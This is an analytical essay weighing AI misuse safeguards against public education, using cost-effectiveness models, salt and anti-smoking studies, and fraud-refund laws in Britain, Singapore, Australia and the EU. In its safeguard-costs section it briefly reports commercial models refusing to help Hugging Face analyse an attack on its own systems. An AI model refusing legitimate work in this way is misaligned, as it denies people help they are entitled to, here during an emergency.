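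The next table combines the earlier coverage estimates with estimates of s over a safeguard's first year. The values of s are judgements and include switching to other models and to methods without AI.

| Type of misuse | Likely substitution, s | Harm prevented, c(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed help with chemical or biological weapons | 0.2–0.7 | 27–79% |
| Sexual images of children or of identifiable people | 0.3–0.8 | 14–67% |
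| Advanced hacking | 0.4–0.9 | 5–54% |
| Misleading pictures about health or politics | 0.5–0.9 | 2–35% |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | 0.6–0.95 | under 1% to 20% |
| Written scams | 0.8–0.95 | under 1% to 6% |

Substitution is lowest for weapons because few people can make them without expert help, and less capable models may not provide enough. The range for sexual images is wide because it covers both people following a trend and people who would pay for a specialized app. For hacking, substitution depends largely on whether the attack needs one of the newest models. Voice fraud has a higher range because several companies sell cloning tools with weak checks. Written scams have the highest range because almost any model, or a person, can write them.

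## Comparing the costs of safeguards and education

The first section's formula compares how much harm safeguards and education prevent, but not what they cost. A safeguard that prevents only 5 per cent of written scams may be worth having if it costs almost nothing, while a course that prevents 15 per cent may not be worth a day of everyone's time. Health economists have a standard way to include cost, and have applied it to a similar choice between changing a product and advising the people who use it.

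### Cost per harm averted

The basic measure is net cost divided by the harm averted. CDC's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* defines net cost as the cost of a programme minus the medical bills and lost work it prevents. In its example, screening 10,000 women for chlamydia costs $23,844 and saves $13,033 in treatment for pelvic inflammatory disease, so the net cost is $10,811. The screening prevents 10.6 cases of the disease, at a net cost of about $1,020 per case.

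To choose between two programmes, economists use the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the price of the extra benefit from the more effective one:

**ICER = (net cost of B − net cost of A) / (effect of B − effect of A)**

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the first section's example of 1,000 scam calls, education prevented 15 frauds and the safeguard prevented 30, each of which would have cost the victim $5,000. Suppose that education costs $15,000 and the safeguard costs $105,000, before subtracting any losses prevented. Education then costs $1,000 per fraud prevented and the safeguard costs $3,500, so each looks worthwhile by itself. But choosing the safeguard instead of education means paying $90,000 more to prevent 15 more frauds, or $6,000 per additional fraud, which is more than each victim would have lost.

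Health economists often measure benefits in a common unit, either the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year in full health, or the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is a healthy year lost. NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments are worth their price, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for new medicines.

The harms of AI misuse have no common unit. Dollars per fraud can't be compared with dollars per fake sexual image, and the CDC limits cost-effectiveness analysis to programmes that affect the same outcome. The calculations below therefore deal with fraud, where both the harm and the cost of preventing it are measured in money.

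### Less salt in the bread, or advice to eat less of it

An Australian study, *Cost-effectiveness of interventions to reduce dietary salt intake* (2010), modelled legal limits on salt in processed food, a voluntary scheme for manufacturers and advice from dietitians. The legal limits and the voluntary scheme both saved the health service more than they cost. Dietary advice cost A$100,000 per disability-adjusted life year averted under the most favourable assumptions, even when only the people at highest risk received it.

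*Cost-effectiveness of interventions to reduce salt intake*, Cobiac's summary from the same project, puts the usual cost of advice at A$160,000 per DALY averted for people with high blood pressure and A$260,000 for everyone whose blood pressure raises their risk. The project's limit for good value was A$50,000. Cobiac accepts that dietitians can help the average patient cut down on salt, but each patient needs a professional's time and benefits only slightly.

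*Modeling health gains and cost savings for ten dietary salt reduction targets* estimates that the legal limits would also avert 110,000 DALYs, about twenty times the 5,300 averted by the voluntary scheme.

In England the difference between legal and voluntary action was much smaller. *An economic evaluation of salt reduction policies* estimated the effects of four policies over ten years and found that all four would save money. Change4Life, the advice campaign that Adams and colleagues criticised for requiring a lot of individual agency, would gain about 1,960 years of life, and labels showing salt content would gain about the same. Voluntary changes to recipes would gain 14,560 years, and compulsory changes would gain 19,320.

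Making salt reduction mandatory therefore increased the benefit about twentyfold in Australia but by only a third in England. The likely reason is that the two models assumed very different voluntary schemes. Britain's targets worked well at first, and average salt intake in England fell by 15 per cent between 2003 and 2011, according to Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*. But intake had risen slightly again by 2018, and manufacturers met only half of the grocery targets for 2017. A law adds little while most companies cooperate but a great deal once they stop, and the same is probably true for AI developers.

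Bandy's team also estimated the effects of full compliance with the 2024 targets. Adults would have eaten about a sixth less salt without changing their diets, gained 243,000 QALYs and saved the National Health Service £1 billion over their lifetimes. Life expectancy would have risen by an average of only six days for women and 15 for men, which is a good example of Rose's prevention paradox.

*Cost-effectiveness of salt reduction to prevent hypertension and CVD* (Schorling, Niebuhr and Kroke, 2017) reviewed 14 economic evaluations containing 62 modelled scenarios, 57 of which saved money. Individual dietary advice was generally poor value, but mass awareness campaigns were surprisingly good value because they reached many people at a low cost per person. A course for every employee is more like individual dietary advice than a mass campaign.

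One of the review's results also shows how a ratio can mislead. Food labelling in England had the best-looking figure, a saving of more than 300,000 international dollars per year of life gained, mainly because the total saving was divided by fewer than 2,000 years. A policy that saved the same amount and added more years of life would have a worse ratio, which is why CDC reports savings as a plain total.

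Only six of the 14 evaluations in Schorling's review included costs to society as a whole, a weakness that matters more for AI than for bread. The Australian project included only costs to the health sector, which leaves out what a baker spends on changing a recipe. An equivalent study of AI safeguards would include the fraud prevented but leave out the developer's computing bill and the losses to users whose requests were refused, which make up most of a safeguard's cost. Users also always notice a refusal, while customers may not notice slightly less salt in their bread.

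### Campaigns that paid for themselves

The best evidence for education comes from American campaigns against smoking. In 2000 a campaign called "truth", funded by a legal settlement with tobacco companies, began telling teenagers how those companies manipulated them. A later version, FinishIt, was aimed at people aged 15 to 21 and cost $162 million between 2014 and 2016. Hair, Holtgrave and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth*, calculated its value with this formula:

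**R = (C − A × T) / (A × Q)**

R is the net cost per QALY and C is the cost of the campaign. A is the number of people it kept from becoming long-term smokers, T is the medical cost saved for each of them, and Q is the number of QALYs each gains. (This A is not the number of misuse attempts in the first section's formula.)

Earlier research estimated that FinishIt stopped 301,930 young people from taking up smoking. Hair and colleagues cut this to 143,417 because fewer than half of those who start go on to smoke for life. Avoiding $22,553 in medical costs for each of the 143,417 saved $3.07 billion more than the campaign cost. Even if it had saved no medical costs, the campaign would have cost only $1,076 per quality-adjusted life year.

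The paper's most quotable figure, a return of $174 for every dollar spent, needs more care. About $144 of it is costs that smokers would have borne themselves, mainly the value placed on dying early, and another $24 would have fallen on their families. The rest of society gained about $7. Most of the paper's authors worked for Truth Initiative, the organisation that ran the campaign. The evidence that the campaign worked comes largely from surveys in which young people who had seen more of it smoked less, but those who already disliked smoking may have paid more attention to the advertisements.

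But the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* found that the campaign would pay for itself if it prevented 7,186 people from becoming smokers, and Hair's estimate is about twenty times that.

Two federal campaigns were also cost-effective. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of the first federally funted antismoking campaign* found that a 2012 campaign featuring former smokers cost about $480 for each person who quit and $2,819 for each early death it prevented. FDA's *The Real Cost* reports that another youth campaign saved $180 for every dollar spent, though Hair and colleagues put the figure at $128.

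In *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era* (2026), Laroia and Slaiman, two former advisers at the US Federal Trade Commission, propose that states put part of the money from lawsuits against technology companies into a "Digital Resilience Fund". The fund would pay for media literacy courses, worker training and independent watchdogs to address harms such as voice-cloning scams and deepfakes.

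The funding idea is sensible, but the returns from tobacco education probably won't carry over to fraud. Hair and colleagues value each smoking career prevented at about $197,000, whereas the typical fraud in the first section's example costs $5,000. A $162 million campaign would have to prevent about 32,400 such frauds to cover its cost, which is possible in a large country. A campaign of that size that cut losses by 1 per cent would pay for itself if the frauds it could affect cost at least $16.2 billion.

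The bigger difference is that a teenager has time to decide that cigarette companies are contemptible, while a target of fraud has to remember the advice during the call, when the caller may be imitating her daughter's voice. The closest match to "truth" would be a campaign that made it shameful to create fake sexual images, because it would try to change the behaviour of the people who cause the harm. Laroia and Slaiman credit the fall in smoking to new laws as well as the campaign, so even their example combined education with legislation.

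### What safeguards cost

Building a safeguard initially takes staff time and testing. For its first weapons classifiers, Anthropic had 183 people spend more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype. It then held a public challenge of about 3,700 hours and paid the winners $55,000, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*. The developer has to repeat some of this work whenever someone finds a new way around the safeguard, but the cost doesn't grow with the number of people it protects.

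Computing costs do grow with use, because the classifiers have to check every exchange. Anthropic has published figures for both generations of its system.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Model used for the computing figure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.0 |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of traffic |
| Traffic used for the refusal figure | 5,000 conversations | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

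For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running a model, the first system would add $237 million and the second about $10 million. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Opus is more expensive to run than Sonnet, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a bigger bill. Still, most of the improvement seems to be real. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system uses less than a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate version, which used about 50 per cent more than the 2025 design. Applying both changes to 23.7 per cent gives about 0.9 per cent, close to Anthropic's reported figure.

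The refusal figures are harder to compare. The 2025 figure was an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. The 2026 figure is the share of live traffic that the system would have blocked during a month in which it blocked nothing, and some of those requests may have been dangerous. The two figures may also use different units. If 0.05 per cent applies to single exchanges and a conversation contains ten of them, up to 0.5 per cent of conversations could include a refusal, which would be no improvement. The actual share would probably be lower, because refusals would cluster in a few conversations about chemistry or biology.

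Even a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 500,000 refusals per billion requests. Suppose users spend two minutes rewording each refused request. American employers paid an average of $49.46 for an hour of work in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). At that hourly cost, the 500,000 refusals waste about $820,000 of people's time. If one in every hundred also makes a researcher lose a full working day, that adds about $2 million, so a few serious interruptions can cost more than all the trivial ones. For example, when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its own systems, they caused a delay during an emergency.

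These figures cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. A fraud filter would have to screen far more ordinary requests. If a refusal takes two minutes of a user's time, worth about $1.65, preventing one $5,000 fraud is worth roughly 3,000 refusals. If only one scam attempt in ten succeeds, preventing one attempt is worth about 300. Suppose one invoice email in 1,000 were fraudulent. A filter that couldn't distinguish a scammer's email from a bookkeeper's would refuse 999 bookkeepers for every scammer, more than three times the number justified.

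Loss of privacy is the hardest cost to express in money. *Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that a developer could watch for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and investigate them. This would catch persistent attackers, but also toxicologists and crime novelists with legitimate questions. No market sets a price on having a stranger read one's conversations, so a cost comparison is likely to count this loss as zero, which is certainly too low.

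### What education costs

Employers pay for courses and fake phishing emails, but their employees' time usually costs more. UC San Diego Health's phishing trial included 19,789 employees. At $49.46 an hour, giving that many people one hour of training a year costs about $979,000, and probably more at a hospital, because many of the staff are doctors and nurses. Giving the same hour to 100 million workers would cost $4.9 billion. The FinishIt campaign's whole budget would cover only 3.3 million workers.

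One hour a year may also not be enough. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within four or five months, and another in which the gain disappeared after one month. An employer who repeated the hour every four months would pay $2.9 million a year. They also cite research finding that training can cause stress and make people tired of warnings.

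Following the advice takes time as well. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that it is rational for people to ignore security advice, because the effort costs them more than the attacks would. The paper's abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), gives the example of a person who spends a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing. That comes to six hours a year, worth about $300 at today's average labour cost. Even if the habit works every time, it is worthwhile only if the person would otherwise lose more than $300 a year to phishing. If leisure is valued at half the price of work, the figure falls only to $150.

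Herley's argument applies less to advice that people rarely have to follow. Calling a relative back after an urgent request for money also takes a minute, but hardly anyone has to do it every day. In the earlier example, 100 such calls took 100 minutes, worth about $82, and saved $500 on average. A good course should therefore teach habits for rare, suspicious situations and leave daily checking to software.

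Education can also make people distrust what is real, as Geissler's illustrated list of errors may have done. A parent might ignore a genuine plea for help, or a voter might dismiss a true news report. No one has put a price on these harms, and most budgets will leave them out, along with the loss of privacy.

### Where the two break even

Ignoring costs for the moment, a safeguard prevents more harm than education when c(1 − s) is greater than r·e. Rearranging this gives the highest rate of substitution at which the safeguard still does better:

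**s < 1 − r·e / c**

Suppose education reaches 24 per cent of people and cuts their risk by 19 per cent. These are the completion rate and the most favourable result from the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health. Harm then falls by 0.24 × 0.19, or 4.6 per cent. A safeguard with coverage of 0.9 prevents more than that unless about 95 per cent or more of blocked misusers find another tool.

A better programme might reach half of all people and cut their risk by 30 per cent. Harm would fall by 15 per cent, and the break-even rate of substitution would drop to about 83 per cent.

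The first set of inputs may be too pessimistic. The trial's overall reduction in clicks, about 9.5 per cent, was roughly twice what these two inputs imply. Coverage also makes a big difference, and for most kinds of fraud it is far below 0.9. The table gives the break-even rate of substitution for each combination.

| Coverage, c | Education cuts harm by 4.6% | By 9.5% | By 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
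| 0.9 | 95% | 89% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 81% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 53% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 5% | Education always prevents more |

For written scams, the earlier estimates were 5 to 30 per cent for coverage and 80 to 95 per cent for substitution. With 20 per cent coverage and substitution in that range, even the weakest education in the table would prevent more than the safeguard. For cloned voices, the comparison depends on whether services require proof of consent. If they do, coverage might reach 50 per cent, and a safeguard would do better than weak education unless more than nine in ten blocked scammers switched.

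### Adding unequal costs

If the safeguard costs k times as much as the education, it prevents more harm per dollar only when:

**s < 1 − k × r·e / c**

| Safeguard's cost compared with education's | Break-even s if education cuts harm by 4.6% | If by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 97% | 92% |
| The same | 95% | 83% |
| 4 times as much | 80% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 49% | Education is always better value |

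Coverage is 0.9 throughout this table. An expensive safeguard can still be better value than weak education, but it loses to good education quickly.

Suppose AI-enabled fraud costs a country $50 million a year. A $1 million course that cuts harm by 4.6 per cent prevents about $2.3 million of losses, at a cost of 44 cents per dollar averted. A $4 million safeguard with coverage of 0.9 prevents $13.5 million, at 30 cents per dollar, if 70 per cent of the misusers it blocks switch to other tools. If 90 per cent switch, it prevents $4.5 million, barely more than it costs, at 89 cents per dollar.

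The cost of training also grows with the number of people trained, by about a million dollars for every 20,000, while a safeguard protects more people at no extra cost. This is a strong reason for a government responsible for tens of millions of people to look first at safeguards, or at broadcast campaigns that cost a few dollars a person. It hardly matters to a single hospital deciding what to do about its own staff, because the hospital can't build safeguards into somebody else's model.

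### Why the two benefits don't simply add up

A fraud succeeds only if it gets past the safeguard and then deceives the target, so each measure can prevent only the fraud that would get past the other. In the example with 70 per cent substitution, the safeguard leaves $36.5 million of fraud. The course then prevents 4.6 per cent of that, or $1.7 million, instead of the $2.3 million it would prevent alone. Likewise, once people have taken the course, the safeguard prevents $12.9 million instead of $13.5 million.

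The course still pays for itself in this example, but it wouldn't recover its $1 million if the safeguard prevented more than about 56 per cent of the harm, because too little fraud would remain for it to prevent. Likewise, a developer deciding whether to add an expensive filter should count only the fraud that existing measures fail to stop.

Multiplying is valid only if the two measures work independently, which they may not. If a filter mostly stops clumsy scammers and a course mostly helps people spot clumsy scams, the two prevent many of the same frauds, and the combined benefit is smaller. The measures can also help each other, for example when people learn to check for a developer's watermark.

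### Many scams, or one provider

The calculation so far counts only fraud that uses AI, so it understates the benefit of education. Learning to hang up and call back also protects a mother from a scammer who plays a recording of a stranger crying, or who sends a text message claiming to be from her son. Suppose the country loses another $200 million a year to similar frauds that don't involve AI. If the course works equally well against them, it prevents 4.6 per cent of $250 million in losses, or $11.4 million, for the same $1 million cost.

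The safeguard still prevents $13.5 million in losses, but only if every major provider adopts it. If only one provider adopts it, and misusers make 40 per cent of their AI-enabled attempts with that provider's model, the safeguard prevents $5.4 million, less than half as much as the course.

How broadly education applies depends on what it teaches. Guo's most effective lessons covered the faces made by one image generator, so they were tied to a product, just as a safeguard is. A rule to confirm large payments through a second channel applies to any fraudulent request for one, whichever tool the scammer used to write it.

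## Who bears the harm that remains

In the first section's example, a safeguard and a course together cut fraud losses from $500,000 to $297,500, so about 60 people still lose $5,000 each. Better measures would lower that number, but no safeguard stops every misuser and no course makes everyone cautious. The targets bear the remaining loss unless a law or contract shifts it to someone else.

The choice of measure also affects who gets the blame. Suppose a government relies on a campaign urging families to agree on a code word. If a mother hears a clone of her daughter's voice on the phone and wires money without asking for the word, she seems to have made a mistake. If the government had instead relied on voice-cloning services to check that people consent to having their voices copied, the same loss would look like the failure of the service that copied the voice, even though neither she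 nor the scammer did anything differently.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this, without having to decide who is to blame, is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent any accident that would cost more than the precaution.

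At least four parties could stop a cloned-voice fraud. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 calls, 100 successful frauds and $500,000 in losses. The costs are invented, and the developer's and target's costs come from the previous section.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost | Frauds prevented | Remaining losses plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $0 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Developer | Requires proof that the voice's owner agreed | $105,000 | 30 | $455,000 |
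| Platform or phone company | Blocks faked numbers and scam accounts | $50,000 | 20 | $450,000 |
| Bank | Questions and delays suspicious payments | $60,000 | 40 | $360,000 |
| Target | Takes a course and learns to call back | $15,000 | 15 | $440,000 |

The target's precaution is the cheapest per fraud, at $1,000 compared with the bank's $1,500, but most targets don't take it, so most of the harm remains. The bank achieves the lowest total cost because it sees every payment and can delay one while the customer calms down. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff framed the test as who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and then act on the comparison, and a frightened parent on the phone is badly placed to do either.

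Without a rule requiring it to repay customers, the bank may not take the precaution. It would spend $60,000 to save its customers $200,000 and gain little beyond goodwill. If it has to repay them, the same precaution saves it a net $140,000.

The best answer may involve several parties. Once the bank acts, the course still prevents nine of the remaining 60 frauds, which saves $45,000 at a cost of $15,000. The developer's safeguard would then prevent about 15 more, which would save $76,500 at a cost of $105,000. The safeguard would cost more than it saves for this group of targets, but it would be worth the money if it also protected a second group of the same size.

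The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost also changes with the type of misuse. For the fake sexual images made with Grok, it was the company that ran both the model and the platform.

Calabresi also wanted to spread losses, because $5,000 hurts one family far more than a fraction of a cent hurts each of a million bank customers. A bank can spread the cost of refunds through its charges, so it may make sense for the bank to pay even for frauds it could not have stopped.

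### Mandatory refunds in Britain

Britain makes payment firms bear much of the loss from authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer persuades the victim to send the money herself. Since October 2024, her bank has had to repay her, usually within five business days, and the firm that received the money pays half of the repayment. The bank may deduct up to £100 and need not repay more than £85,000. It can refuse a customer who took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself.

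The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned a review of the scheme's first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The review estimates that losses over Faster Payments, the main instant payment network, were 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

Frontier could not compare firms with and without the rule, because the rule applied to all of them at once. Its best evidence is that the firms with the highest fraud rates improved the most. The five firms with the most scam money as a share of payments received cut that share by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the least cut it by no more than 23 per cent. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without the rule, because firms tend to have a more ordinary year after an unusually bad one.

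In February 2026, before the review came out, Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs told Payment Expert (2026) that Britain had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". The later figures suggest that refunds led banks to prevent some fraud, but also that scammers moved to international transfers, which the scheme doesn't cover. Annual losses on those transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that rise, the extra losses offset more than half of the £73 million gain.

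Firms also spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork. Frontier adds £18 million for prevented frauds that would not yet show up in the data, then subtracts the firms' costs and the £39 million. The result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier still thinks the scheme is worthwhile because fraud would probably have grown without it, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it.

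The share of losses that victims get back depends on which losses are counted. Firms repaid 65 per cent of all the APP losses that Frontier measured, up from 54 per cent before the rule. PSR (2026) reports 88 per cent for the 18 months to March 2026, but counts only claims that qualify for a refund. Even those include some payments that firms don't have to refund, which may be why Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports a rate of 97 per cent for claims under the scheme. For a victim who doesn't yet know whether she qualifies, 65 per cent is the most useful figure. Her chances also depend on her bank, since the rate ranged from 21 to 94 per cent between firms, though some recorded losses differently.

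The scheme would not have helped either of the two women in the first section, because Deborah Del Mastro wired her money abroad and Angie McCaw handed cash to a courier.

### Whether refunds make people careless

Moral hazard means that people take less care because someone else will pay for their losses. Frontier found no evidence of it. Banks rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, and the PSR reports that the share of claims rejected for this reason had fallen to 2 per cent by early 2026.

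This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Banks told Frontier that the caution test is hard to use even when they believe a customer was careless, so a low rejection rate doesn't show that customers are careful. Only 24 per cent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the scheme existed. People can't become reckless because of a refund they have never heard of, so recklessness could increase as more of them learn about the scheme.

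Older figures are more reassuring about whether refunds make people careless. In 2023, members of a voluntary refund code repaid 68 per cent of their customers' losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Other firms, excluding one with its own refund guarantee, repaid 17 per cent. Yet average losses on payments under the code were only about a quarter of those outside it. Refunds may not explain the lower losses, because many members were major banks, which may have had better checks. But if refunds made people very careless, losses under the code would probably have been higher.

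False claims also seem rare. Firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value because they concluded that the customer had invented the fraud, though some firms suspect more cases than they can prove.

### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore ties repayment of scam losses to a failure by a bank or a phone company. Its Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 through official guidelines (Allen & Gledhill, 2024). In a chart, IMDA, the country's media and telecoms regulator, calls the order of liability a waterfall. The bank pays if it failed in one of its duties, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties, the phone company pays if it failed in one of its own, such as filtering scam texts. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

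This gives each firm a clear list of duties but no reason to do more. It also covers only phishing that leads to payments the customer did not authorise. A mother tricked into sending money by a copy of her daughter's voice is not covered, because she authorised the payment.

According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, scam losses in Singapore were a record S$1.1 billion in 2024 and S$840 million in 2025 as of November. The totals include many scams that the framework doesn't cover, so they can't show whether it works.

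Australia will spread duties more widely. Banks, phone companies and digital platforms will have to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and one free complaints service will handle disputes with all three (ASIC, *Scams Prevention Framework*). Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, so there are no results yet. Gilbert + Tobin (2026) report that a firm could face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and that victims will be able to sue for damages. Under draft rules from May 2026, victims with verified losses below A$3,000 would get their money back without a full investigation.

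The EU is close to adopting its own refund rules. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the Payment Services Regulation on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The rules would apply 21 months after entering into force, so refunds are unlikely before late 2028.

The agreed text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026). Article 59 requires a bank to refund a consumer in full if a scammer posed as that bank, using what looked like the bank's phone number or email address. The consumer must promptly report the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank can refuse if it proves the consumer was grossly negligent.

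Article 59 doesn't cover a scammer who poses as a relative, but Article 65 may sometimes help. A bank with objective reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment, and if it doesn't, the customer bears none of the loss. The bank must also prove that it followed this rule. But an unusual payment alone doesn't justify suspicion, so a mother who sends one large transfer to a stranger could still lose her money.

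| | Who pays | A domestic transfer to a caller with a cloned relative's voice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving firms, half each | Refund of up to £85,000 | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | Bank, then phone company, if either broke a duty | No refund | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms that broke their duties | Depends on the breach; automatic below A$3,000 under the draft | Most duties start in March 2027 |
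| EU | Mainly the bank | Refund only if the bank ignored good reasons for suspicion | Final vote due on 14 December 2026 |

Banks object that they are paying for other companies' failures. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) criticises the expectation that banks compensate victims even when the fraud starts elsewhere. British figures show that most APP fraud does start elsewhere. Online platforms account for 69 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of the money lost, and calls and texts account for 12 per cent of cases and 31 per cent of the money. The average fraud that starts with a call or text therefore costs about six times as much as one that starts on a platform.

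The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up will owe money to banks that have refunded customers. In Britain, Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the PSR planned to consult formally on its scheme in December 2026. But all four systems leave out the company whose model copied the voice.

### What AI developers owe for misuse

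EU law now holds developers responsible for failing to prevent one kind of misuse. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI tools designed to make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which took effect on 2 December, also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards and corrects reported misuse.

Under the regulation's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A developer that meets this standard complies with the rule even if a determined user still gets an image. Any fine for breaking the rule goes to the state, so the woman in the picture has to seek compensation under another law.

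The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help a woman harmed by a fake image. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the producer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless, including injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damaged property. The woman could bring a claim if she had such psychological damage, but she would have to show that the tool was defective. Someone who lost only money to a cloned voice could not use the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

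In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to prove that an AI company's fault caused harm. Fraud victims who want to sue a developer therefore have to rely mostly on each country's ordinary negligence law.

The United States has no general federal law that makes AI developers pay for a stranger's misuse, so victims there depend mainly on state law. To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. The developer can argue that the scammer's crime was the real cause. That defence is weaker when the crime was easy to foresee, and a voice-cloning company that asks users only to tick a box would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen fraud. But many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

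American law also gives online services broad protection from liability for what other people post. Courts have not settled whether this protection covers text, images or audio that a company's own model produces. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models lets the state fine developers that break their safety and reporting duties, but it doesn't give victims of misuse a new right to sue.

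The biggest obstacle may be identifying the tool. Del Mastro had no way to tell which one copied her daughter's voice, or whether the callers had used one at all. A levy on every voice-cloning service could compensate people like her without that information. But it would also charge careful companies for frauds that careless ones made possible, and would leave them little financial reason to stay careful unless the rate depended on their safeguards.

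### What became of the EU's literacy duty

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed encouraging companies to do this instead of requiring it, as part of a package to simplify the law, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

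The final version keeps a duty but weakens it. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that since 27 July 2026 companies must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. Under the regulation, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. A&O Shearman (2026) describe this as a compromise between national governments, which wanted a voluntary approach, and the European Parliament, which wanted a more demanding one.

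Judging by the phishing trials, the new wording is more realistic about what a course can achieve. A company can promise to hold a course without being able to guarantee that a tired employee will remember it. But a company could now do the minimum, such as showing a short video once a year, and claim to have complied.

Neither version of Article 4 did much for the targets of misuse. The article covers employees and others who operate AI systems for a company, so it never required anyone to teach a parent about cloned voices. The new payment rules come closer because they require phone companies and the largest online platforms to tell users how to recognise, avoid and report fraud, and to send alerts when new scams appear.

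The regulation that softened the literacy duty also introduced the ban on systems without adequate safeguards against fake sexual images. Lawmakers thought the literacy duty burdened small firms, and they had just seen from Grok what harm a missing safeguard could cause. They may not have meant the changes as a general judgement about the two approaches.

### Who loses the most

Older people tend to lose more money at a time than younger people, though they do not always lose it more often. In the US Federal Trade Commission's figures for 2024, the median loss was $417 for people in their twenties, $1,000 for those in their seventies and $1,650 for those aged 80 or over. Among people who reported a fraud, 44 per cent of those in their twenties had lost money, compared with 24 per cent of those in their seventies.

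These figures cover only people who filed reports. If older people are more likely to report a scam that failed, the share of them who lost money will look lower than it is. The Commission's yearly figures also cover all fraud, so they can't show how much of it involved AI.

The Commission's data book for 2024 divides losses by age and state, but not by income or the victim's language. Complaints may also underrepresent some communities. Devesh Raval, an economist at the Commission, compared complaints with victim records from the agency's own cases and found that people in mostly Black and Hispanic areas complained less than the number of victims there would suggest. A government that targets its fraud courses at the places with the most complaints could therefore miss people who need them.

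The dollar amount lost is also a poor measure of hardship. Losing $5,400 is painful for a family with $200,000 in savings, but it may leave a family with $6,000 unable to pay rent.

Refund rules can reduce this inequality or add to it. If a British bank deducts the full £100 from a refund, a customer who loses £150 bears two-thirds of the loss, while one who loses £5,000 bears 2 per cent. Vulnerable customers are exempt from the deduction, but a poor customer may not count as vulnerable. Australia's draft rule would do more for people with small losses, who rarely have the means for a long dispute.

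Refunds also depend on what victims do for themselves, like health advice, which better-off people find easier to follow. A victim has to know she can claim, then contact her bank, answer its questions and, in the EU, go to the police. Only half of British APP victims seek their money back. The new EU rules require banks to offer free human help with reporting stolen cards or passwords, but only in an official language of the country concerned. A recent immigrant who doesn't speak one may struggle even to report what happened.

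### The dispute over individual responsibility

Critics argue that literacy programmes make individuals responsible for dangers that companies created. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make this case about public policy in general in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They argue that research on changing individual behaviour has produced disappointing results and drawn attention away from changing the system, and that companies have encouraged this focus on individuals because it helps them avoid regulation.

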